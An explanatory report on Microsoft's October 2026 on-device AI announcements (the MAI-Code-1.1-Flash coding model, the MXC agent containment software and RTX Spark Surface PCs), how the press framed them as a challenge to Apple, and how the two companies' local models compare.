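# Microsoft's October 2026 on-device AI announcements as a challenge to Apple

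## What Microsoft announced on 7 October 2026, and what on-device AI means

On Wednesday 7 October 2026 Microsoft held an event in San Francisco about Windows, its operating system for personal computers, and Surface, its own line of PCs. Most AI services run in data centres. The user's computer sends a request over the internet, and a model on a server there produces the reply. Microsoft wants the PC to do some of that work itself and the data centre (the "cloud") to handle the jobs that are too heavy for the PC. It calls this arrangement hybrid intelligence.

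Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that a model achieves little by itself and that local models, the software around them and the machines have to work together, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*. Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows and devices, presented the changes to the operating system. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined Nadella on stage. Pictures on Microsoft's *Windows and Surface October 2026 news* (2026) also show Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, talking with them.

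Microsoft showed a model for writing computer code, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, running on a PC. It released Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that confines an AI agent to the files and network destinations a policy allows. It also opened orders for two computers with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, the Surface Laptop Ultra and the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a machine for developers. Reuters' *Microsoft brings more AI to PCs as it challenges Apple* (2026) covered all three announcements. Nvidia's Huang praised MXC most strongly, saying that agents are "a complete nonstarter" without it. He was speaking as a partner, since Nvidia supplies the chip in the new computers and is adopting MXC.

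### What it takes to run a model on a PC

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text or code. To run the model, a computer has to hold those numbers in memory and repeatedly do arithmetic with them. A local, or on-device, model runs on the user's own computer or phone. Quickenden (2026) recounts in *Windows, AI Agents and Hybrid Intelligence* that Microsoft ran a coding model with 137 billion parameters at the event while airplane mode was on. Nothing could therefore have passed to a server.

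Models read and write text in tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. Cloud AI providers usually charge by the token, and an agent can use far more tokens than a person who asks a chatbot a question.

An agent is software in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives the example of a coding agent that inspects code, calls other tools and updates files, such as GitHub Copilot, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. In a later demonstration on an RTX Spark machine, Copilot searched a whole codebase for unused code and obsolete settings, followed up what it found and planned how to remove it. Each file it opens adds more text, and so more tokens, for the model to read.

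Agents also raise a safety problem that ordinary programs mostly do not. A developer writes an ordinary program in advance, so someone can check it before it runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that an agent often generates new code for each request and then runs it. An agent with the full authority of the user's session can do anything the user can, which is why Microsoft announced a security tool alongside a model and a laptop.

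Whether a computer can run a model depends largely on its memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, the model's 137 billion parameters take up about 274 gigabytes (GB), which is too much for even the largest Surface Laptop Ultra because it is more than twice that machine's 128 GB of total memory.

Quantization gets around this by storing each parameter with fewer bits, somewhat as one might round prices to the nearest ten cents. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) reports that MAI-Code-1.1-Flash takes up 276 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 53 GB after compression. The compressed version mixes precisions, averaging roughly three bits per parameter. Other things being equal, a smaller model also runs faster, because the computer has less data to move through memory for each token it generates.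 Quantization loses some accuracy, and rounding too coarsely makes a model worse at its job, so much of the engineering is finding out which parameters tolerate coarse rounding.

Besides its parameters, a working model keeps in memory a running store of the text it has already processed (the KV cache). This store grows with the length of the text and can become very big when an agent reads through a large codebase. In *Local AI in GitHub Copilot* (2026), a developer who blogs as El Bruno describes trying to run a 52 GB model on a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory and four graphics cards with 16 GB each (64 GB in total). It ran out of memory because the Copilot app had set aside room for 262,145 tokens of text. That room had to be on the graphics cards, so the ordinary memory did not help. The model ran after El Bruno reduced the permitted length of text.

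Unified memory removes that limit. The main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, so a machine with 128 GB can hold the 53 GB model and have about 75 GB left for the running store, the operating system and other open programs. Apple has built Macs this way for years, and RTX Spark brings the same design to Windows. Vijayan measured a median of 51 tokens per second on an RTX Spark PC with a 120,000-token input. At that rate, writing a 1,000-token reply takes about 20 seconds.

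### Why run AI locally, and what it costs in quality

Privacy is one of three reasons people usually give for local AI, because a model on the laptop can process a document without sending it elsewhere. Herrera reported the example of a user who has Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant for Windows, gather every file needed for a tax return without contacting the cloud. Companies with legal duties about where their data may go have an even stronger reason to keep it local. But a local model does not guarantee privacy, because an agent with internet access can still send files elsewhere.

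Microsoft's main argument for on-device AI was cost. A model on the user's own machine carries no charge per token, which the company calls "unmetered intelligence". Holmes reported in *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI, Following Apple's Breakout Hit* that Microsoft promised customers lower bills, and that Apple's Mac mini had already become popular with developers for running models. Because buyers pay for the hardware at the start, they save money only if they use the machine enough. Reuters noted that Microsoft, for its part, would be moving work from its own expensive data centres to computers that its customers have paid for.

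The remaining reason to run a model on the device is that it responds without waiting for a server and works offline. Avoiding that wait matters when sorting files or changing a setting. In a long coding job, it matters much less than how quickly the model generates tokens, and a data centre can apply far more hardware to each request than a laptop has.

A large drawback of on-device AI is that the models that fit on a PC are smaller and generally less capable than the best cloud models. Microsoft bills RTX Spark PCs as bringing users last year's frontier capabilities, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*, an article for the trade publication CRN. For last quarter's frontier capabilities, buyers will need a much larger deskside machine built around Nvidia's DGX Station. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) describes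 the coding model as "lightweight", even though it takes up about two fifths of the memory in the top Surface laptop when compressed.

On 17 November, less than six weeks after the event, GitHub (2026) added two successor models to Copilot, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash. It recommended the larger one for deep debugging and for reasoning across an entire codebase. Developers would most want to avoid paying by the token for those jobs. Hybrid intelligence is "hybrid" because Microsoft expects people to keep using the cloud for the hardest work, and much depends on how well the software identifies that work.

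### From 2024 to the October event

Both companies had moved into on-device AI before 2026. In May 2024 Microsoft introduced Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a dedicated processor for AI tasks. The following month Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac that handles some requests on the device and sends others to Apple's servers.

Copilot+ PCs sold in large numbers but changed little about how people used a PC. Davuluri said at the event that they make up over 40 percent of the laptops being built for business, and that Windows machines run models locally more than two trillion times a month. The examples were search, imaging and video calls, which are modest jobs. *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* (Bowden, 2026) describes "a period of stagnation" before the new plans. In October,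 Microsoft showed a different kind of local AI, with a model large enough to do sustained programming work.

Much of what Microsoft announced had been public since June. On 2 June 2026 it released an early developer preview of its containment software, MXC. Ubergizmo's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra* (2026) reported that Microsoft unveiled the laptop the same day, with up to 128 GB of unified memory and a release promised for the autumn. Apple announced a new Mac mini and a new Mac Studio, its compact desktop computers, on 25 August and put them on sale on 22 September, fifteen days before Microsoft's event. The laptop and MXC were both public twelve weeks before Apple announced those Macs, which weakens the case for reading the October announcements as an answer to them.

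### What Microsoft had released, and what it had only promised

Only MXC was released in finished form that day, becoming generally available for Windows 11. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Nvidia's OpenShell among the agents that already supported it, with Anthropic's Claude Code to follow. Microsoft said company IT departments would "soon" be able to manage MXC through Intune, its tool for administering fleets of computers.

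The local coding model took a few weeks longer. In *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*, Nikoletich and Schaefer (2026) promised that by the end of October Copilot would choose automatically between a model on the PC and one in the cloud. By 4 November El Bruno could select MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as a local model in the Copilot desktop app, after installing some missing software by hand. El Bruno's machine had older Nvidia cards instead of an RTX Spark chip, so developers did not need a new Surface to try the model.

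It is less clear whether the automatic choice between PC and cloud arrived on time. That choice was to come from HydraFusion, GitHub's system for routing a task to one or more models. On 30 September GitHub (2026) was still offering HydraFusion as a research preview. It could give a task to a single model, try a cheaper model first and use a stronger one if the draft fell short, or have a second model review the first one's work. On 28 October GitHub (2026) made it generally available as Copilot Fusion, and on 17 November GitHub (2026) extended it to the web, mobile devices and Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment. However, a system can choose among models without choosing between a laptop and a data centre. Copilot Fusion's release is weak evidence that the Windows part is finished, because a service that works in a web browser and on a phone does not depend on a local model.

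The features for people who do not write code were the furthest from release. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, a Windows forum's copy of the company's announcement, says Copilot "will be able to" use files and recent activity on the PC, act on the user's behalf and call on local models. Microsoft gave no date beyond "in the coming months", and on 19 October Bowden still described such features as on their way.

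The table shows the status of each announcement on 7 October and in early December. "Unconfirmed" means that the only evidence for a release is Microsoft's October schedule.

| Announcement | On 7 October 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MXC for Windows 11 | Released | Generally available |
| Management of MXC through Intune | Promised "soon" | Unconfirmed |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on a PC | Demonstrated; due in Copilot by the end of October | In use locally by 4 November (El Bruno) |
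| Automatic routing between PC and cloud | Experimental preview due in October | Copilot Fusion released on 28 October (GitHub); routing to local models unconfirmed |
| Nvidia's Nemotron and DeepSeek V4 Flash, adapted for RTX Spark | Promised, no date | Unconfirmed |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | Orders open | Due to ship from 16 October |
| RTX Spark PCs from Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI | Orders open | Due to ship from 16 October |
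| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box (US only) | Orders open | Due in November; deliveries unconfirmed |
| Windows PCs built on DGX Station | Promised for later in 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Copilot's hybrid features | Promised "in the coming months" | Still to come on 19 October (Bowden); release unconfirmed |
| Improved Windows Search | In preview for Windows Insiders, Microsoft's volunteer testers | Wider release unconfirmed |
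| Copilot inside Windows Search | Promised for some markets later in 2026 | Unconfirmed |

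## How Reuters and other outlets set Microsoft against Apple

Reuters wrote in the opening sentence of its story on the event that Microsoft's coding model and security technology were "challenging Apple's push to bring more AI into personal devices". Two paragraphs later, after describing Microsoft's bet that some work could move from its Azure data centres to customers' machines, Reuters added that Apple was pursuing the same opportunity with its new Macs.

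Only those two sentences in the first nine paragraphs are about Apple. Five of the nine paragraphs cover MXC and the control of agents, and another covers Nvidia's chance to break into Windows PCs, a market that Intel and Advanced Micro Devices dominate. In the nine paragraphs, Reuters quoted Nadella and Huang about security but not about Apple, and did not compare any Microsoft product with an Apple one.

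It is also a little odd that Reuters applied the word "challenging" to the model and the security tool and introduced the Surface Laptop Ultra only afterwards, since the laptop has an obvious counterpart in the MacBook Pro, Apple's high-end laptop. The phrase "personal devices" is also vague about which Apple product is being challenged. It could mean a Mac on which a programmer runs agents all day, or an iPhone on which someone asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to find a message.

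### Two weeks earlier, Apple was the challenger

On 22 September, the day the new Mac mini and Mac Studio went on sale, Stephen Nellis of Reuters had presented Apple as the challenger to Microsoft and Nvidia. MacDailyNews, a site for Mac enthusiasts, summarized his report in *With new Macs, Apple aims to take on Microsoft and Nvidia* (2026). Apple was telling companies that running AI on a Mac could cost less than renting Microsoft's cloud or paying OpenAI or Anthropic by the token. Some of the machines cost nearly $20,000. In one demonstration, Apple linked four Mac Studios to run a trillion-parameter model, which debugged graphics code with all four machines plugged into one power socket.

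Johny Srouji, Apple's hardware chief, said, "Once you have the machine on your desk, you've paid for it." Microsoft makes the same argument when it talks about "unmetered intelligence". Microsoft said in response that it was working with chipmakers on Windows tools for local models and investing in RDMA, which lets one computer read another's memory directly. Apple uses RDMA to connect Mac Studios.

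The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, gives the companies the same roles as MacDailyNews, which a reader might suspect of tilting the story because it ended its summary by remarking that smart companies buy Macs. The newspaper's retelling, *Apple aims to take on Microsoft, Nvidia in a rush to lower* (2026), describes Apple as challenging the whole model of cloud services and data centres that Microsoft and Nvidia promote.

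The two Reuters stories describe partly different contests, although they look like a simple reversal. In September Apple's main target was the data centre, and in October Microsoft set its own PCs against Apple's devices. Microsoft can appear on both sides because it sells both the cloud services that local AI would replace and the operating system for most of the PCs that would run it.

Which company looks like the challenger also depends on the market. Apple has under 5 percent of business computers, according to the estimate Nellis cited, so any Apple pitch to companies looks like a challenge to Microsoft. Apple had the hit product among small desktop machines for running agents, so Microsoft looks like the challenger in that market.

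### Who was answering whom

The one direct link Nellis reported between the two launches was that Apple was positioning its desktops against the Windows PCs Microsoft would show in October. By this account, Apple's September launch was partly a response to Microsoft's October event, which Apple could anticipate because Microsoft had shown so much in June.

In *Microsoft teases new era of AI-driven devices at annual developer conference*, a Reuters article from 2 June, Nellis and Dastin described Microsoft as trying to control the whole AI system, from agents to PCs to its own models, and so lock in business customers. Microsoft executives showed the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box running a model with 120 billion parameters. Nellis and Dastin noted that the new PCs would compete on price with Apple's premium computers.

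Another Reuters piece that month, by Soni and Rooprai, covered the hardware in more detail. Nvidia's chip could make Windows machines competitive with Macs for the first time on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. On 2 July, The New York Sun made the comparison in a headline, *Finally, With the Help of Nvidia, Microsoft Builds a MacBook Rival* (Anderson, 2026), before anyone outside the companies knew the laptop's price. Reuters' October headline therefore repeated a comparison that journalists had been making for four months.

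Microsoft and Nvidia started work on the laptop well before the recent rush to buy Mac minis for AI, though accounts differ slightly on when. Huang described it as four years in the making, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains why the new Surface Laptop Ultra is* (Moore, 2026). Brett Ostrum, who runs Microsoft's Surface business, told The Verge that Nvidia began privately showing what its chips could do around the time of the Copilot+ PC launch in 2024.

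For that reason, Holmes's description of the October announcement as Microsoft's response to the Mac mini cannot explain where the laptop came from. It is more plausible as an account of how Microsoft chose to present its PCs that month. Reuters' *Apple launches faster Mac mini, Mac Studio to tap AI boom* (2026) reported in August that the Mac mini had become popular with people who run autonomous agents such as OpenClaw at home, and that some Apple stores had run out.

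At its October event, Microsoft described much the same use for small Windows desktops. It had prepared software to make OpenClaw easier to install on Windows, with MXC's protections included from the start, and it hoped people would leave these machines running agents around the clock at home or in an office. These details come from the Chinese technology site ifanr's *Windows 迎来 AI 时代最大更新，拉来黄仁勋跟 Mac 宣战* (2026). They are better evidence for Holmes's reading than the laptop is.

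Apple seems to have been responding to its customers. It usually announces new Macs in October or November. *Apple Caught Off Guard by AI Demand for Mac Mini* (Charlton, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news service, that unexpectedly strong business demand for AI hardware led Apple to move the announcement up to August. The Information titled its own longer account *How Apple Stumbled Into AI Hardware Success With the Mac*. Apple had adopted unified memory in 2020 to make batteries last longer, and the design later proved suitable for AI models.

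AppleInsider's *Why AI is driving demand for Mac mini and Mac Studio* (2026) disputes that AI is why Apple could not make Macs fast enough, though it agrees that AI gives businesses reasons to buy more of them. If AppleInsider is right, the boom that Microsoft was supposedly answering was smaller than the headlines suggested.

Both companies saw developers and businesses looking for ways to avoid token bills, and each had hardware available or on the way. Each then found the other a useful comparison. On balance, the order of events does not support the view that one company was simply responding to the other.

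### How other outlets told it

Other journalists covering the event named different rivals for Microsoft. Herrera, writing for the business magazine Fortune, treated the event as an overhaul of Windows by a company trying to find its place in AI after its alliance with OpenAI weakened. Herrera listed its competitors as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead in the most advanced models, and Meta, which has a personal assistant called Muse.

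CRN's readers sell and install computer systems for companies, and Millward wrote mostly about agent security and how IT departments can control it. The article mentions Apple because Microsoft had "taken shots" at one of Apple's chips. Millward's second article, published the next day, also led with MXC. In Engadget's roundup, *Everything announced at Microsoft's Windows and Surface event*, Holt (2026) used a neutral headline and emphasized the agent features in Windows.

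Writers covering the laptop were much more willing to name Apple. The Verge published a behind-the-scenes article on how Microsoft built its "MacBook Pro competitor". Ghoshal (2026), in *Microsoft rivals the MacBook Pro with an Nvidia chip and repairable design*, presented the Surface as an alternative to the MacBook Pro for demanding work. On TechRadar, Williams (2026), in *Microsoft RTX Spark Surface Laptop Ultra pre-orders open to rival MacBook Pro*, limited the comparison to local AI. However, TechRadar ran that piece as a deals article, where a comparison with the MacBook mainly shows shoppers what sort of laptop to expect.

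ifanr ran the most warlike headline, in which Microsoft brings in Huang to declare war on the Mac. The article was calmer, with Microsoft's speed comparisons with the MacBook Pro in the introduction, but ifanr identified hybrid intelligence as the centre of the event and the laptop as sample hardware for it.

In *Microsoft Comes to Kill the MacBook Again*, the columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) doubted that Microsoft could win the contest with Apple, pointing to several earlier Surface devices that had not noticeably reduced sales of the iPad or the MacBook. Siegler expected the new laptop to beat a MacBook Pro at local AI but probably lose to it at ordinary computing. No independent benchmarks existed then. Five weeks later, Hardawar (2026) also judged, in the headline of *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, that the laptop still lags behind Apple.

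Siegler's stronger argument is about buyers. The laptop starts at $2,599 with 24 GB of memory, too little for the large models Microsoft was demonstrating. The 128 GB version costs $5,899. For $100 more, a developer could buy the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, which avoids a laptop's compromises over power. Siegler wondered how many people need a very expensive machine for local models and also need to carry it around. Apple, meanwhile, had targeted the cheap end of the laptop market with the MacBook Neo.

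The table compares the coverage by headline, by the rivals each writer named and by the evidence each relied on.

| Article | Subject of the headline | Rivals named | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 7 October | More AI on PCs, as a challenge to Apple | Apple; for Nvidia, Intel and AMD | The announcements; executives on agent security |
| MacDailyNews, on Reuters' story of 22 September | Apple taking on Microsoft and Nvidia over AI costs | Microsoft, Nvidia | Apple's demonstration; Srouji; market estimates |
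| Herrera, Fortune | Windows revamped for agents | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Copilot's move into Windows; Microsoft's strategy |
| Millward, CRN, 8 October | Hybrid intelligence, agent security, new PCs | Apple, through its M5 Pro chip | MXC's controls; Microsoft's speed figures |
| Holmes, The Information | Nvidia-powered PCs following Apple's hit | Apple, through the Mac mini | The Mac mini's popularity with developers |
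| The Verge, as Siegler quotes it | How Microsoft built a MacBook Pro competitor | Apple | Interviews with the Surface team |
| ifanr | War on the Mac | Apple | Microsoft's speed figures |
| Siegler | Another attempt to kill the MacBook | Apple | Earlier Surface products; prices |

### What the companies said about each other

Microsoft itself has described its laptops as competitors to Apple's. Ostrum told The Verge that the Copilot+ PCs of 2024 were "really aimed at MacBook Air", Apple's lighter and cheaper laptop. Microsoft had wanted to compete with the MacBook Pro too, but the chips available then were not powerful enough. In the passage that Siegler quotes, Ostrum said that when Nvidia showed what it was working on, using its chip "made a ton of sense" as a way to compete with the MacBook Pro.

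Ostrum was a manager talking to a reporter about a product that was about to go on sale, and so had good reason to name a prestigious rival. But Microsoft also seems to have thought some MacBook owners might switch. Millward reported that until 23 November it offered up to $1,000 back to people who bought a Surface Laptop Ultra and traded in an eligible MacBook Pro.

According to ifanr, Microsoft also compared the Surface with a 16-inch MacBook Pro with the M5 Pro chip, and said the Surface produced the first token of a reply 2.1 times as fast, generated images 4.3 times as fast and generated video 6.2 times as fast. Microsoft selected the tests and supplied the figures itself. The wait for a first token depends largely on how quickly a machine reads the prompt, and a short wait doesn't mean the rest of the answer will arrive quickly.

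Microsoft's product page, *Surface Laptop Ultra*, also advertises up to 5.1 times as many frames per second as the same kind of MacBook Pro when previewing 3D scenes in Unreal Engine, a program for making games. This figure needs even more care, because the Surface reaches it with an Nvidia feature that uses AI to generate extra frames between the ones the computer has fully drawn. It therefore measures how smooth the preview looks more than how much drawing each machine can do.

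According to MacDailyNews, Nvidia declined to comment for Nellis's September story, but Huang had said that the company was focused on expanding what Windows PCs can do rather than on competing directly with Apple. This fits badly with ifanr's headline but does not really contradict Ostrum, because Nvidia and Microsoft want different things from the same laptop. Nvidia can do very well without any Mac owner switching, if people who would have bought a Windows PC anyway choose one with its chip over one with an Intel or AMD chip. Microsoft already supplies the software on all those machines. For its Surface business, which also has to compete with Dell, HP and Lenovo, Mac users are worth pursuing.

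It also explains why Axios' *Scoop* (2026), written just before the June unveiling, could describe the Nvidia partnership without focusing on Apple. The article presented the new machines as Microsoft's second chance at AI PCs after its first attempt stumbled.

Apple does not appear to have responded publicly to the October event. It had already made most of its statements about local AI. In July Tim Cook, then its chief executive, called the Mac the "ultimate AI powerhouse" on a call with investors. In August Apple (2026) promoted the most powerful Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB of unified memory, for running enormous models entirely on the device.

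By the end of October, Apple also had a new MacBook Pro with a touch display. In *After using Nvidia RTX Spark for a week, Apple's new MacBook 'PROLED'*, Freeman-Mills (2026) expresses interest in the machine straight after a week with Nvidia's chip. Apple could not have designed a new laptop in three weeks, so its arrival doesn't show that Apple was responding to Microsoft.

### Laptops, business workloads and personal assistants

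The word "challenge" covers at least three kinds of competition here, and the evidence for them is very uneven. It is strongest for laptops. The head of Surface named the MacBook Pro as the target, and Microsoft measured its machine against one and paid people to trade theirs in. This shows what Microsoft intended, but not whether buyers will switch. According to Ostrum, Microsoft had already targeted the MacBook Air with the Copilot+ PCs, an attempt Siegler considers a failure.

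Microsoft and Apple also compete for business spending on AI, though not only with each other. A company that wants an agent to write code or process documents can buy Windows machines or Macs, or keep paying for cloud services.

On the July call, Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said that creative teams at Disney use Macs to reduce token costs and that the French bank Crédit Agricole uses on-device AI for regulatory work (CIO Dive, 2026). Quarterly Mac revenue had grown 29 percent in a year, to $10.4 billion, but that figure covers Macs sold for any purpose, and AI's share of the growth is unknown.

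Microsoft's closest equivalent to Apple's linked Mac Studios is the planned Windows version of Nvidia's DGX Station. ifanr reported that this machine can run models with more than a trillion parameters and that a team could share one among 32 or more agents. The two companies are therefore offering businesses very similar products, but demand is less certain. Tom Mainelli of the research firm IDC told Soni and Rooprai that some companies would test whether local AI works for them in the long run. In June, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported analysts' warnings that businesses might take time to adopt the new PCs.

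The October story's wording is broadest, and least supported, when applied to personal assistants. If "personal devices" means the computers and phones where people keep their messages, photographs and tax records, then Copilot is competing with Siri. Apple included a new version of Siri, called Siri AI, in the software it advertised with the August Macs. It had also promised to split work between device and cloud two years before Microsoft began to talk about hybrid intelligence.

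Microsoft demonstrated something comparable. In the tax example, Copilot also packed the files into one archive and drafted an email to the accountant, asking for permission at each step, according to ifanr. But Microsoft had not released those features at the time of the event. It also has no phone to compete with the iPhone. In June it showed a wearable badge and a small cube with a voice-activated screen, but Herrera noted in October that it had given no update on them since.

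## The AI models each company runs on its computers

The models that Microsoft and Apple built to run on a computer do different jobs. Microsoft's largest model writes and repairs code, while Apple's models take dictation, read text aloud and provide general language features across its apps. The two companies have not published results on any of the same tests, so their results don't establish whose models are better.

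### Microsoft's coding model

Microsoft first released MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as a cloud model in GitHub Copilot on 11 August 2026, two months before showing it on a PC. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) lists its size as 138 billion parameters, while Quickenden reported 137 billion from the event. The model accepts text and images and can take in 256,000 tokens at once, very roughly 25,000 lines of code.

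The model is a "mixture of experts". Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. About 5 billion parameters, under 4 percent of the total, are used for any one token, so a PC does far less arithmetic than the model's size suggests and can run it at a usable speed. All 138 billion parameters still have to stay in memory, because the model may use different experts for the next token.

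Microsoft started from a partly trained version of another of its models, MAI-Thinking-1, and trained it further on about two million artificial tasks of the kind an agent does. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success, with more than 150,000 practice environments. Microsoft also trained the model with Copilot's "harness", the software that gives the model files and runs the commands it writes. A model trained this way should do especially well in Copilot but may do less well in other tools.

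The model is a cheap assistant for routine coding. GitHub (2026) classes it as a "small-tier" model for lightweight work, and Visual Studio Code's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) recommended the model's predecessor for exploring code, making small changes, writing tests and fixing bugs.

Microsoft AI kept the full 256,000-token limit in the compressed version for PCs. It recommends a machine with more than 120 GB of memory, and only the 128 GB version of the new Surface laptops meets that recommendation. Microsoft planned experimental access in the Copilot app, Copilot CLI (the command-line version for developers) and the editor Visual Studio Code.

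It is unclear whether developers may build the model into their own products, as they can with many open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters for others to use. In August, Microsoft tied use of the model to its own product terms and GitHub's, and described it as intended for commercial use within Copilot. When Microsoft AI offered the model for download in October, it named no separate licence.

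### What the scores measure

Microsoft tested the model against its predecessor and two small cloud models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one if its code change passes the project's tests. In Terminal-Bench, a model must complete tasks through the command line. In the other tests, it builds web apps from a description or a picture. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, with the average number of tokens per task in brackets.

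| Test | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 72.6 (8,600) | 71.6 (10,800) | 69.8 (20,900) | 69.2 (9,400) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.9 (17,000) | 51.7 (14,200) | 49.4 (25,500) | 60.7 (21,900) |
| Text2WebApp (Microsoft's own) | 74.1 (17,100) | Not given | 11.5 (60,000) | 58.3 (36,400) |
| ScreenShot2WebApp (Microsoft's own) | 42.1 (10,500) | Not given | 10.0 (33,900) | 39.3 (26,600) |
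| Vision2Web Level 3 | 11.5 (15,100) | Not given | 13.7 (36,500) | 10.1 (3,700) |

Almost all of the new model's improvement over its predecessor is on Terminal-Bench. The one-percentage-point gain on SWE-Bench Verified is five more problems solved out of 500. Microsoft AI reported that the new model uses 25 percent fewer tokens per task in Copilot, but it used about 20 percent more than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench.

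Microsoft ran every model in the same harness with the same settings. That is fairer than comparing scores from different set-ups, but it still favours the model that Microsoft trained in that harness. Haiku's 11.5 percent on Text2WebApp is so far below the other two scores that the set-up may explain some of the gap. Microsoft's evidence from daily use avoids this problem but shows smaller gains. The share of the model's code that developers kept rose by 4 percent, and return visits rose by 9 percent.

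All these scores are for the cloud version. Microsoft published them in August, and the compressed model for PCs followed in October. Microsoft AI described the compressed model's performance on SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench as "comparable" to the full model's but gave no figures. The cloud version beat GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench by only 2.2 percentage points, so a three-point drop from compression would put the compressed model behind GPT-5.4 mini.

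### The smaller Windows models

Few PCs have 120 GB of memory. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) describes two smaller models for PCs with less, which the company announced at its developer conference in June. Aion 1.0 Instruct handles short text jobs such as summarizing, rewriting and working out what a user wants. Aion 1.0 Plan has 14 billion parameters and is meant for agents. It can reason about a request, call other programs, manage files and hand parts of a job to other agents. It can take in 32,000 tokens at once, an eighth of the coding model's limit, which is enough for a folder of letters but not for a large codebase.

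Microsoft did not say exactly which PCs can run the models, only that Plan would come with Windows on "capable devices". At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, 14 billion parameters take up about 7 GB. That would fit on a PC with 16 GB of memory, but without much room for other programs.

Instruct is smaller than Phi Silica, the language model already in Windows, so it should run on many more machines. Phi Silica uses the AI processor in Copilot+ PCs, and in June Microsoft began previewing it on capable graphics processors too.

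Microsoft (2026) released an early version of Instruct for developers to test in its Edge browser on 2 June, and promised to publish the model's parameters in July. Plan was due "in the coming months". In September, Signal65's *Unmetered Intelligence* (2026), a report on Windows as a system for agents, listed both models under "Shipping / coming", which doesn't show whether Plan had reached users.

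### Apple's on-device models

Apple presented its third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM 3) at its developer conference in June. Two of the five models run on devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Apple offers it only on its most capable chips.

Core Advanced resembles a mixture of experts, but Apple changed the design so that most of the model can stay out of memory. The full model sits in flash storage, where a phone or laptop keeps its files. Reading from flash is too slow to load new experts for every token, so Core Advanced selects a set of experts as it processes the prompt, loads them into memory, and uses them for part of the reply before selecting again. Parameters that every request needs stay in memory throughout.

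At four bits per parameter, Apple's whole model would take up about 10 GB, and its largest active portion only 2 GB. Apple did not publish the actual number of bits, but said it had used quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the model learns to work despite it. Microsoft's coding model can use different experts for every word it writes, which takes far more memory. Apple gave up some of that flexibility to fit a fairly large model on an ordinary device.

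Apple's published evaluations cover different abilities from Microsoft's, and none tests coding. Apple employees preferred AFM 3 Core's answers to those of its 2025 predecessor on 45.6 percent of prompts, preferred the older model's on 23.3 percent, and had no preference on the rest. Apple's results for Core Advanced cover speech. Listeners scored its voice 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for Apple's existing system, and graders preferred its dictation by 44.7 percent to 17.6 percent.

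These results show progress since 2025, but Apple compared its models only with its own earlier ones. It also tested Core Advanced with 1 billion parameters active, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the model reasons with its maximum number active. The evaluations date from June, when the software was still in beta.

Apple built the models with Google's help. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Apple distilled them from Google's Gemini models. In distillation, a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one's output. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* says the finished models contain no Google code. Both accounts can be right, because a distilled model can gain much of the larger model's ability without containing any of its code.

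By contrast, Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) says the company trained the first version of its coding model without distilling from other companies' models. That independence matters commercially because Microsoft has long depended on OpenAI, but it doesn't show which company's models are better.

### How Apple serves developers

Apple lets other companies' apps use its on-device model through the Foundation Models framework, a Swift programming interface. A note-taking app, for example, can use it to summarize notes without paying a cloud provider or including its own model. Since June, according to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*, developers have also been able to use the framework with Claude, Gemini or any other model whose provider supports it. They can also send images with a prompt, and change the model and its tools partway through a session.

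The framework is mainly for adding AI features to apps. Developers write the apps in Xcode, Apple's programming environment. Xcode has an on-device model that completes lines of code, a far smaller job than an agent's. Developers can also connect Xcode to a model running on their own Mac or to larger models from other companies, which AppleMagazine reports include Gemini.

Developers can download a third-party open-weight model and run it on a Mac with MLX, Apple's open-source library for machine learning on its own chips. Apple is encouraging this use. *WWDC26 Highlights* features a session on running local agents on the Mac with MLX.

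### One coding request on each system

Suppose a developer has a booking calendar that loses every appointment on 29 February, and asks an agent to fix it and run the tests.

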